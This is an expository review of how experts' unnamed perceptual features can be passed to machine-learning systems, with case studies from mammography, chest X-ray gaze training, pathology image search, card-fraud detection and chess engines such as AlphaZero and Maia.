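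Developers can avoid these mistakes by training models on whether the women later developed cancer instead. Clairity Breast, a risk model authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, learned from 421,499 mammograms and whether the women developed cancer over the next five years, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk*. Another model, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Image-Based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Using Attention*, had an AUC of 0.747 on cancer-free mammograms of women who developed cancer between 5 and 55 months later. That is far above the 0.555 for radiologists' glimpses, although the two studies used different images and defined a cancer-free mammogram differently.

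These models may have learned the texture that radiologists sense, or something else that predicts cancer. One way to find out would be to test whether a model's score combined with radiologists' first impressions predicts cancer better than the score alone. Gandomkar and colleagues ran this test on a program that detects existing tumours, but testing a risk model would be more informative because it does not depend on a visible tumour.

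Some software is trained on both patient outcomes and radiologists' judgments. The program in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* has one component trained on which women developed cancer within five years. Another was trained on radiologists' subjective ratings to rank normal mammograms by difficulty. The radiologists did not have to explain what made an image difficult.

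### Training classifiers on radiologists' gaze

Many signs of disease have a location, so a record of where radiologists look could help a classifier even if they don't describe what they see. Researchers can penalize the classifier for attending to other places, as Fel and colleagues did with players' maps. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) instead darkened the parts of the image that the expert had not looked at.

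They had eye-tracking records from five radiologists and three radiologists in training, each of whom had read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. Every fixation (a brief pause of the eyes) brightens the area around it by

m = α · max(0, 1 − d/r), with r = 50 + τp/10

Here d is the distance from the fixation in pixels, τ is the fixation's length in milliseconds and p is the width of the pupil in millimetres. The weight α is 1 when the recording is fully reliable. A fixation of 200 milliseconds with a 4 mm pupil has a radius r of 130 pixels, so a point 65 pixels away gets half the full brightness. The researchers added up the fixations from one reading, smoothed the result and multiplied it by the X-ray. This produced 5,685 darkened versions of the 80 X-rays.

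They trained seven kinds of network on these to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe), then retrained only the final layers on the ordinary X-rays, so the finished systems need no eye tracking. They tested the systems on 2,897 other X-rays from the same hospital group and on two outside collections, where the task was only to separate normal from abnormal. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from networks trained without gaze. F1 is a measure of accuracy that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

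| Source of the gaze | F1, same hospital group | AUC, COVID-19 collection | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists and a trainee | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Every group of readers produced a significant gain in the first two columns of the table, but the only significant change on MIMIC-Eye was a decline with single readers. Vision transformers performed worse with gaze even within the hospital group. The best single reader there, whose gaze raised F1 by 3.81 points, ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, so a small trial may not show whose gaze is worth recording.

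It is also unclear how much of the gain came from gaze. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only the final layers of the comparison networks, but all layers of the gaze-trained ones. A better comparison would have trained all layers on the same 80 X-rays with random areas darkened. Networks trained on a single reader's gaze improved only slightly, which suggests that extra training alone was not enough, but they also had only about an eighth as many darkened images as those trained on all eight readers' gaze.

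Riju, Joy and Anwar (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, report larger gains on MIMIC-Eye. Training their system to match radiologists' fixations raised AUC by 4.4% and F1 by 13.3%. Unlike Kittisut and colleagues, who only tested on MIMIC-Eye, they also trained on it. Their system received transcribed text and marked boxes along with each image, so the result is weaker evidence of what gaze adds to an X-ray alone. Even after this training, the correlation between the system's attention and the radiologists' was only 0.306.

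Gaze partly records where the lungs and heart are. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), which introduces a system trained on radiologists' gaze, analysed 41 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read. The radiologists looked longest at the four central squares of a four-by-four grid, and their eye paths had an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. A system could learn much of this shared pattern from anatomy. Gaze also helps little with features that have no location, such as the texture in the mammograms.

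### Searching for tissue that looks alike

Pathologists who are unsure of a diagnosis often look for similar cases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search tool built at Google for this purpose. It turns a picture of tissue into a list of 128 numbers and shows the past cases with the most similar lists, along with their diagnoses.

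The pathologists who helped to design it wanted to control which kind of similarity counted. Some of the patterns that mattered to them filled the whole picture, and they described these with words such as "sheets", "rosette" and "silky". SMILY gives them three ways to refine a search:

- They can crop the picture to the region that matters, and SMILY searches with that region alone.
- They can mark search results that have the right look. SMILY averages the lists for these examples and searches again from the average.
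- They can move a slider for a named concept, such as "fused glands". SMILY then adds a multiple of a concept vector to the list for the original picture, which moves the search towards tissue with more of that concept.

To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which concepts were present in 100 pictures. About 20 labels gave almost the same vector as the full set.

Other pathologists then rated how strongly the desired feature appeared in the results on a seven-point scale, without knowing which results came from a refined search. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping, from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples and from 2.6 to 5.4 with sliders. Another pathologist, who saw the sliders' results but not the sliders' names, identified most of the concepts. For fused glands, this pathologist also named three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands.

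Twelve pathologists used SMILY for three difficult prostate images and an ordinary search tool for another three. All of them preferred SMILY, and on average they trusted it more and rated its results as more useful (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.7). Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Marking examples suited features that the pathologists could not describe, and one called it "an intuitive feeling of 'this looks like this'". But each round took a median of 86 seconds, compared with 15 for the sliders, and the examples often shared an irrelevant feature. One pathologist noticed that the examples he kept choosing contained a lot of stroma, the tissue between the glands, and corrected for this with a slider. Others used the fused-glands slider to see where a borderline case fell between two grades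 of cancer.

The sliders worked better, but somebody had to name the concepts first. Cai and colleagues suggested letting users train new concepts as they worked. A pathologist could then group 20 pictures that look alike in some way and get a slider for whatever they have in common, whether or not it has a name. Google's *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (2019) announced this work and a second paper on the search method. Later research on medical AI has continued to study how doctors can fit a system that makes mistakes into their usual work.

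### When the list of clinical concepts is incomplete

Concept bottleneck models also depend on a list of concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that such a model derives its answer only from the listed concepts, so it loses any other information in the image. In the comparison by De Santis and colleagues, even the best model with concepts from an outside source was about 15 percentage points less accurate on skin lesions than the original classifier, though missing concepts probably account for only part of that gap.

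A common remedy is to add a side channel, one or more extra numbers that the system computes from the image and that have no names. Suppose that a list for mammograms contains only the concept "mass" (a visible lump), but that cancer also depends on an unnamed texture. The following figures are invented:

| Mass | Texture | Women | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 36 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 4 |
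| No | Yes | 20 | 15 |
| No | No | 30 | 2 |

A model that uses only the mass is most accurate when it answers "cancer" for the 50 women who have a mass and "no cancer" for the rest. It is then right for 40 of the women with a mass and 33 of the others, or 73%. With a side channel that detects the texture, the most accurate answer is "cancer" in the first and third rows and "no cancer" in the other two. This is right for 36 + 6 + 15 + 28 women, or 85%.

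But the model's answer now depends only on the texture, so the explanation it gives, "mass: yes", is no longer the reason for its answer. Doctors value concept bottleneck models partly because they can correct a wrong concept and see the answer change. If a radiologist changes this model's "yes" to "no" because the apparent mass is only a fold of skin, the answer stays the same.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that, with a side channel, accuracy stayed nearly the same after up to 55% of the concepts were removed, but the model could learn to ignore the remaining concepts. The proposed solution is to switch off the side channel at random during training so that the model has to learn to use the concepts too. Switching it off more often makes the model rely more on the concepts but can reduce its accuracy.

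*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes another approach, in which correcting a concept also changes the side channel. The model learns how the two tend to vary together. With one concept score c and one unnamed number u, the standard formula for variables with a joint normal distribution is

u_new = u + [Cov(u, c) / Var(c)] · (c_new − c)

If the score for "mass" and the unnamed number u each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, lowering the score by 2 lowers u by 1.2. The correction can then affect the answer even if the model relies mainly on u. This helps only to the extent that u is related to the named concepts. A radiologist still cannot correct u directly, or tell whether it reflects the texture of the tissue or the make of the scanner.

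## What makes fraud detection different?

A radiologist and a system that receives the same mammogram work from the same pixels. The radiologist can at least point to something in the image, because even people who know nothing about mammograms can see a picture. A fraud analyst, who decides whether suspicious payments should go through, starts from a row in a table that lists an amount, a time, a merchant and some codes. Pointing to a row of numbers is less helpful to a layperson, and the reason for suspicion is often in other rows or not in the table at all.

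Language models have similar trouble. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) argues that these models cannot easily interpret columns of numbers and codes because they learned mainly from ordinary text. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes language-model agents that investigate card fraud and reports that the agents struggled with raw tables unless they also received charts of the data.

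### One card payment

Suppose an online shop receives these three orders (the example is invented):

| Time | Card | Device | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | A | 7 | Gift card | €50 |
| 14:03:05 | B | 7 | Gift card | €50 |
| 14:03:50 | C | 7 | Headphones | €180 |

Nothing in the third row is unusual, since plenty of people buy headphones in the afternoon. An analyst who looks up the device notices that it was in use for another purchase 45 seconds earlier. A programmer can pass this on to a system as a derived feature, meaning one that a computer calculates from the recorded data:

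time since last purchase = t − max{ tⱼ : dⱼ = d, tⱼ < t }

Here t and d are the time and device of the current order, and tⱼ and dⱼ are those of another order.

However, an honest shopper who goes back for a forgotten item could also produce a value of 45 seconds. The analyst was probably more worried that each order used a different card. The number of different payment cards used on the device in the past hour would capture this, since it is three here and would be one for the forgetful shopper. A family sharing a tablet might also reach three, so the analyst may have considered that gift cards are easy to resell. An analyst who explains the decision as "too many orders too fast" is describing the feature only roughly, like the chick sexers who said "round".

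The hard part is thinking of the right formula for a feature. Once somebody has found it, passing the feature on is much easier than in medicine, because a computer can apply the formula exactly to every payment. But no formula can use facts that nobody has recorded, such as what the analyst learns by phoning the cardholder, or that the delivery address is an empty house.

### Late labels, few frauds and opponents who adapt

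A bank often learns of a fraud only when a customer complains, whereas a doctor who orders a biopsy knows that a result is coming. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. The large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. If a system were trained on this week's payments, many frauds would therefore be labeled as legitimate. One remedy, in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), is to train one classifier on investigators' quick feedback and another on the delayed labels, then combine their scores.

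Some transactions are never labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Investigators can check only a small share of alerts, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely read their card statements. When a system declines a payment, usually nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing labels from delayed ones. A delay unrelated to the system's decision or the right answer only makes accuracy measurements out of date, but labels that are missing because of the system's decisions bias those measurements. For example, a system that wrongly declines every order from a shared family tablet would never receive the labels that could correct it.

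Fraud is also rare. The Spanish bank BBVA gave researchers data on about 904 million payments, which included 122,913 reports of fraudulent card use, or about one for every 7,400 payments. A system that approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report recall, the share of frauds a system catches, at a fixed rate of false alarms.

Finally, fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance because radiologists have learned to recognise it. If the shop blocks the third card on a device within an hour, fraudsters can switch devices or wait. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls this adversarial drift and says that, until the labels arrive, developers can detect it only if the payments themselves also start to look different. Putting a feature into words therefore carries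 a risk that it doesn't carry in medicine, because fraudsters could use the description to avoid detection. A slow elicitation procedure might also produce a feature that no longer works.

### Analysts' concepts as training labels

Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, has worked with university partners on building analysts' concepts into its systems. This is the company's own research, and it uses private data from an online retailer, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

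In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) worked with fraud analysts to list concepts such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history", then built a concept bottleneck model around them. Labelling millions of payments by hand would have cost too much, so they linked existing rules in the retailer's fraud system to the concepts. For example, any payment that triggered a rule about a user trying several cards in the past week was labelled both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Specialists supervised 300 such links, which provided rough concept labels for 9.3 million payments.

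Three analysts also labelled 1,561 payments by choosing concepts from the list. The system trained on the rough labels had an average AUC of 0.84 on new rough labels but only 0.54 on the analysts' labels, barely better than guessing. It had learned the rules, which evidently did not match well with what the analysts meant by the same words. After further training on 1,000 of the analysts' payments, the average rose to 0.61 on the other 561. The score for "suspicious items" rose from 0.29 to 0.71, but the scores for four of the 12 concepts fell, including "suspicious customer", from 0.46 to 0.36. Balayan and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have understood some concepts differently from one another.

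Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, trained networks on 4.8 million payments with rough concept labels, then adjusted only the final layers using a small set of expert labels. They report improvements of 9.26% in predicting concepts and 417.8% in detecting fraud. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison system had learned from just 842 payments and caught about 15% of frauds at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The new system also received millions more correct fraud labels, which probably account for most of the gain.

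A fairer comparison appears in the appendix to *ConceptDistil*, by Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a concept bottleneck model caught 60.6% of frauds, an ordinary neural network 65.6%, and LightGBM, a standard method for tables, 68.3%. With 20,000 frauds, the concept model would miss about 1,000 that the ordinary network caught. The analysts' own labels help to explain why. The table shows how often they chose each concept in a sample of 2,643 payments, drawn from those that the existing system found hardest to judge:

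| Concept | Legitimate payments | Frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Good customer history | 28% | 14% |
| High-speed ordering | 8% | 20% |
| Suspicious delivery | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious device | 9% | 21% |
| Suspicious email | 19% | 30% |
| Suspicious items | 17% | 22% |

Each concept applied to less than a third of the frauds, and most of the concepts that suggest fraud were fairly common among legitimate payments too. The concepts are also vague. A colleague who reads the label "suspicious email" knows which column to look at but not what the analyst saw wrong with the address, much as an attention map shows where a feature is but not what it is.

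Bento and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the fraud classifier unchanged and training a second system to imitate its scores using the concepts. The concepts then help explain decisions but play no part in making them. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) add a graph of how the concepts influence one another and the score. They stress that experts must still supply the concepts, because the method does not discover new ones.

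### Generating features without asking anyone

The rival approach is to have a computer try many formulas and keep the useful ones. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues did this with BBVA's payments in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017). Their program, Deep Feature Synthesis, combines simple operations. One operation might extract the hour from each payment's time, and another might average those hours for each card. The result is the card's typical hour of use, so a payment at a very different hour may be suspicious. Ten operations of each kind, applied to 20 columns, would give 2,000 candidate formulas.

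The researchers obtained 93 features from the payment's own row and 236 when they included the card's history. They trained classifiers and set each one to catch at least 89% of frauds. The table gives the results for 1.85 million test payments. Precision is the share of alerts that were frauds, and the cost includes missed frauds and lost fees from false alarms.

| System | Precision | False alarms | Estimated cost |
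|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 12% | 289,124 | €444,560 |
| Payment's row only | 19% | 162,302 | €915,129 |
| Row and card history | 41% | 53,592 | €678,283 |
| Row and history, weighted by amount | 22% | 133,254 | €255,066 |

Adding the card's history more than doubled precision, which is good evidence that much of what reveals a fraud is outside the row. But the more precise system initially cost more than the existing one because it missed more expensive frauds. Wedge and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each risk score by the payment amount. The final version had 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's system.

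All the test payments came from cards with at least one fraud, so 2.3% of the payments in this part of the data were fraudulent, about 170 times the share in the full collection. If the system in the third row had kept the same error rates on all the bank's payments, only about one alert in 250 would have flagged a real fraud. Its error rates might be lower on cards without fraud, but the researchers left testing on the full collection for future work.

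The program also depends on which records people choose to connect. Wedge and colleagues grouped payments by card, so their program could detect that a card was in use at an odd hour, but it would have needed a table linking payments by device to detect that three cards had shared one. Some features also need more recent data than others. Precision fell only from 0.41 to 0.36 when the researchers updated the card histories every 35 days, because the way a card is normally used changes slowly. But the 45-second gap between orders in the invented example would be useless after even an hour.

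### Features for a system and features for an analyst

A computer-generated feature may work well without meaning anything to an analyst. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, separate the properties that a system needs from those that a person needs. A system needs features that are predictive and in a format it can process. A person may need features that are readable (free of unfamiliar codes), understandable (about something real that the person can reason about) and meaningful (plausibly related to the outcome). The person may also want to trace a feature back to the raw data or recalculate it. Applied to the invented payment, these distinctions look like this:

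| Form of the feature | Ready for a system? | Understandable to an analyst? | Can the analyst recalculate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds since the device's last purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same value rescaled to −1.4 | Yes | No | Only with the scaling formula |
| "Rapid ordering" | Only after someone defines "rapid" | Yes | No |
| "x12", an unexplained combination of columns | Yes | No | No |

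A feature can be understandable without being meaningful. In a child-welfare project, a system treated missing dates of birth for both parents as a sign of lower risk. A screener understood the feature but could not imagine why missing dates would protect a child.

The taxonomy comes from five fields. None of them is card fraud, but in one, security analysts looked for infected computers. They found the relevant parts of the raw logs more useful than derived features, such as the number of failed requests, because they had to check which internet addresses a computer had tried to reach. A fraud analyst who sees "three cards on this device" would probably want to see the three orders too, and might then notice something the feature left out, such as the gift cards.

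### Asking language models for features

Language models can now propose features and write the code to calculate them. *KnowFeat* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model regulators' warning signs, detection rules, evidence from 309 court judgments and 12 opinions from interviews with experts on money laundering. One expert considered payments in border regions combined with activity at night typical of cross-border laundering. The model turned this into a feature that multiplies an indicator for two border regions by the share of payments made outside working hours, so the feature is zero unless both signs are present. The system normally keeps a proposed feature only if its code runs, it separates suspicious cases from others better than random numbers do, and it improves a classifier.

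On simulated bank data, the expert knowledge made no useful difference. The F1 score was 0.971 without any new features, 0.973 when the model saw only descriptions of the columns, and 0.971 when it had all the added knowledge. The original 93 features already gave almost perfect results, so this was a poor test of the experts' knowledge. You et al. describe the interviews as capturing tacit knowledge, but a language model could use the 12 opinions only because the experts had put them into words.

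*SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that examine a dataset, write a fraud classifier and revise it, all without an analyst. The researchers claim an average improvement in F1 of 40.86% over other methods on five datasets. This result doesn't show whether any of the features match what an analyst uses. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) notes that researchers lack systematic ways to evaluate features other than by the accuracy of the final system.

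A more promising method for unnamed features comes from mathematics tutoring. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a language model examples of novice and expert tutors responding to pupils' mistakes, and asked it to write down the steps behind the experts' decisions. Novices given these steps scored closer to the experts than novices given steps that experts had described in interviews. But tutors' replies are text that contains much of their skill, while a fraud analyst's decision may leave only "approve" or "decline" beside a row of codes. There seems to be no comparable experiment with fraud analysts.

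The evidence that fraud analysts use any unnamed features is weak. In a small test, the three Feedzai analysts made the right fraud decision about 60% to 64% of the time. In the expert-labelled set that Belém and colleagues used, 37% of payments were frauds, so approving every payment would have been right 63% of the time. The analysts could still have expertise they can't name, since the emergency physicians were also less accurate than a simple score but knew something the score didn't capture.

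The test for unrecorded expertise could show whether the same is true of fraud analysts, but it requires the outcome of each decision, and a declined payment has no outcome. Analysts' standards may also vary from day to day. Analysts interviewed for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) said that managers often tell them what to aim for, and that the goal may be different on a day such as Black Friday. A bank could reduce both problems by having analysts judge a random sample of payments under fixed instructions and letting all of them through, although some would be fraudulent.

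## What have games shown about features that players sense but cannot define?

Strong chess players often judge a position before they can justify the judgment, as radiologists do with a scan. Such judgments are easier to study in chess because exact rules determine who has won. A fraud analyst rarely learns whether a declined payment was honest, but a chess player can go back and try the rejected move. Researchers also have huge archives of real games, and a computer can play itself to produce as many new positions as they want.

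A computer can test a claim about a chess position by search, working through the possible moves and replies. Researchers can also change a position by one pawn, which gives a cleaner counterfactual pair than any photograph allows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a line of play in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better afterwards if Black has already moved a pawn to h6 and is losing otherwise, which search could prove.

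However, having the right answers does not reveal the features behind them. Chess endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Guid (2010) reports in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* that people mostly find this play puzzling. John Roycroft, a specialist in chess studies, used a tablebase to try to learn how to win with a king and two bishops against a king and knight. According to Guid, this and other attempts to extract knowledge from tablebases had limited success at most.

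### The bad bishop

A bishop moves diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour. Traditionally, a bishop is "bad" if its own pawns stand on that colour, because they block it and it cannot defend the squares in front of them. Players broadly agree on the idea but have trouble saying exactly when it applies, as chick sexers do with the word "round". For example, Chess Programming Wiki's *Bad Bishop* notes that such a bishop is less of a liability when it stands outside its own pawn chain.

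Guid and his colleagues at the University of Ljubljana needed a definition of a "bad" bishop for a program that comments on chess games. Two of them, Guid and Jana Krivec, were strong players and served as the experts. They first wrote rules using features that the chess program Crafty already calculated, such as the number of squares a bishop attacks. These rules matched the experts' judgments in only 59% of 200 positions. Answering "not bad" every time would have scored 60%. The test was harsh, though, because the researchers had deliberately included many positions that the rules labelled "bad", expecting a lot of those labels to be wrong.

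Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, describe what they did instead. The experts labelled the black bishop in 200 positions from real games, and judged 78 of the bishops bad. A program learned if-then rules from 100 of the positions, using Crafty's features, and agreed with the experts on 72% of the other 100. The researchers then improved the rules in rounds:

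1. The program selects the position that its rules get most badly wrong.
2. The experts explain why the bishop in that position is bad or not bad.
3. If they mention something that no existing feature measures, the researchers program a new feature.
4. The program learns new rules, at least one of which must use the explanation to account for that position.
5. The program looks for a counterexample, a position with the opposite label that the new rules handle worse because of the explanation. The experts say what makes the two positions different, and the researchers add this to the explanation.

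In the first position, the experts said that the bishop was not bad, because the pawns did not seriously restrict it. Crafty's measure of mobility counted every piece in the bishop's way, so the researchers added a mobility feature that took only pawns into account. The program then found a bishop that the experts had called bad even though its mobility was high by this measure. The experts explained that it had more pawns on squares of its own colour, some of them in the centre. The researchers added a second feature, a weighted count of these pawns. In the version that Guid describes, a pawn on the central square d5 counts 24 and one on a6, at the edge, counts 2.

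The program combined the two features into a rule:

If mobility ≥ 4 and pawn score ≤ 32, the bishop is not bad.

This rule applied to 39 of the 100 learning positions and was right about all of them. The experts had said only that mobility was "high" and the pawn score "low", and the program worked out the numbers. Later features measured how far the opponent blocked the pawns on the bishop's colour, and how far Black's own pawns blocked the bishop's diagonals. Over eight rounds, the experts' seven explanations led to five new features, and accuracy on the test positions rose from 72% to 95%.

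One explanation did not become a feature. The experts said a certain bishop was not bad, because it could combine with the queen to create serious threats against the enemy king. Other players would understand this, but a program would have needed several sophisticated new features to calculate it, so the researchers moved on to another counterexample.

Guid reports a version of the study with 14 rounds and six new features, which helps to separate the effect of the features from that of the explanations. The table shows agreement with the experts:

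| Learning method | Crafty's features | With six new features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 71% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 89% |
| Rules | 73% | 91% |
| Rules that must use the explanations | – | 94% |

Most of the improvement came from the new features. Requiring the rules to use the explanations added three percentage points, or about six positions. These figures are probably too high, because the experts had examined problem cases from the same 200 positions and could change labels they no longer agreed with. The 95% figure is more reliable because it comes from separate test positions. But in both versions, the same two people supplied the labels, explanations and ideas for features, so neither version shows how well the rules would match other players' judgments.

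### Why one position is easier to explain than a definition

A definition has to work for every position, so the expert must think of everything that could matter, including the exceptions, and decide how much each counts. An explanation of one position needs to mention only what matters there, and it may be false elsewhere. Guid and Krivec found writing a definition hard and slow, mainly because it was difficult to consider all the relevant elements. Možina (2018) says in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* that experts in general cannot provide all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some of the program's results first.

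A counterexample narrows the question further. If two bishops are equally mobile but only one is bad, mobility can't explain the difference, and the expert has to look for another explanation. The program selects cases that its current rules cannot handle, so the experts do not spend time explaining what it already gets right.

Counterexamples also offer some protection against the plausible but false reasons that Nisbett and Wilson described. If an expert gives such a reason, rules based on it will tend to misjudge other positions, and the program can show the expert one of those positions. However, a false reason will go undetected if it happens to fit all the positions in the collection.

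The bad-bishop study doesn't show how much better this kind of questioning is than having experts write their own rules. When the experts wrote rules, they could use only Crafty's features, but in the later rounds they could invent new ones. A fairer comparison would have let them invent features for their own rules too.

### Chess engines that learn their own features

Early chess engines used features that people had named and programmed. Their superhuman strength came from examining an enormous number of positions, not from subtle judgment. Even Stockfish 8, a much later engine, evaluated a position by adding up scores for features such as mobility, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).

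AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without human games or human chess concepts. Its network takes a position and predicts the result of the game and the probability of each move. A search uses these predictions to choose better moves, and the network then learns to predict those moves and the final results. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player while examining far fewer positions than traditional engines. Lc0, a 2018 open-source version of the same design, still competed at the highest level of computer chess in 2023.

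An engine can therefore play extremely well without anyone naming a feature for it. The features it learns may still include ones that people have named, since a network could discover king safety for itself. AlphaZero's strength also comes from search as well as its learned judgment.

### Does AlphaZero represent human concepts?

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was one of the researchers. They took the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation and programmed 116 more concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops. They then tried to predict the value of each concept from AlphaZero's representation of a position:

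ĉ = w·z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers in one layer of the network, ĉ is the predicted value of the concept, and w and b are numbers fitted to human games. A penalty keeps most of the weights in w at or near zero. If the predictions are accurate for new positions, information about the concept is easy to read from that layer.

The pieces on the board already determine the value of every concept, so the network can't add information, only make it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each concept directly from the board. As a second control, they replaced the concept with random numbers to check that the method couldn't fit arbitrary values.

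Researchers found that many chess concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers of AlphaZero's network than from the board, though the predictions tended to be incomplete. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations were best explained mainly by material (the value of the pieces on each side), while king safety and mobility became important only later. Concepts developed in much the same way when the researchers trained the network a second time.

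AlphaZero developed representations of human concepts without seeing a human game, which is some evidence for the natural abstractions hypothesis. But chess is a favourable case, because people and the network follow the same rules and have the same objective. The method used to find these representations works only for concepts that someone has already written as a formula, so it cannot find a feature that players sense but cannot define. Finding a concept in a representation also does not show that the network uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to split the representations into parts without using human concepts, and identified some parts that were related to the choice of move.

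### Teaching grandmasters concepts without names

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero might have and people might lack. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself and selected 3,974 positions in which two strong versions of it preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the best continuation that the search had found with worse ones, and looked for a concept vector v that separated them:

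minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's representation of the position t moves into the best continuation, and zₜ⁻ is the same for a worse one. As in a sparse autoencoder, making ‖v‖₁ small pushes most of the numbers in v to 0. The inequality makes v point towards whatever is more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

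Many of these vectors were useless or represented familiar ideas. To filter them, Schut and colleagues trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated one concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed concepts they could reconstruct as accurately from human games as from AlphaZero's.

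Four grandmasters, players with the highest title in chess, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each of them solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved four new puzzles per concept. They never saw a name or description of a concept. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

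| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black's pawn to h6, then retreated it to that square. The grandmaster called this idea "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before seeing the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

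Schut (2025) reports in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* that scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even at 0.3, the gain would be statistically significant.

The main weakness of the test with grandmasters is that it had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned to look for the sort of move an engine would play, rather than the particular concepts. Schut acknowledges this but doubts that the effect was large, because top players already work extensively with engines. The test with an early version of AlphaZero did have a control, and that version learned faster from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.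 The researchers could have tested the grandmasters similarly by including new puzzles based on a concept the players had not studied.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut concedes that it may not be clear what the example positions for a concept have in common. To get some idea, the researchers measured which named concepts tended to occur with each new one. The concept in the bishop puzzle was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but neither describes it fully. If the grandmasters did learn it, they learned from examples a feature that nobody could define for them, as chick sexers do.

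### Predicting the moves that people play

AlphaZero learned features that help it win, and people may use different ones. Schut suggests that grandmasters follow general principles such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero gives more weight to space and active pieces. People also simplify winning positions to avoid mistakes, or complicate drawn ones to induce them. The difficulty of a position for a human opponent is therefore a useful feature for people, but AlphaZero's training didn't reward learning it because AlphaZero played only against itself.

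*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a chess network based on AlphaZero's design but trained to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. Its nine versions were trained on games by players rated from 1100 to 1900 (higher is stronger). A version could predict more than 52% of moves correctly when the players were near the level it was trained on. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This matched the best result for either of the chess engines Stockfish or Leela (Lc0) at any level.

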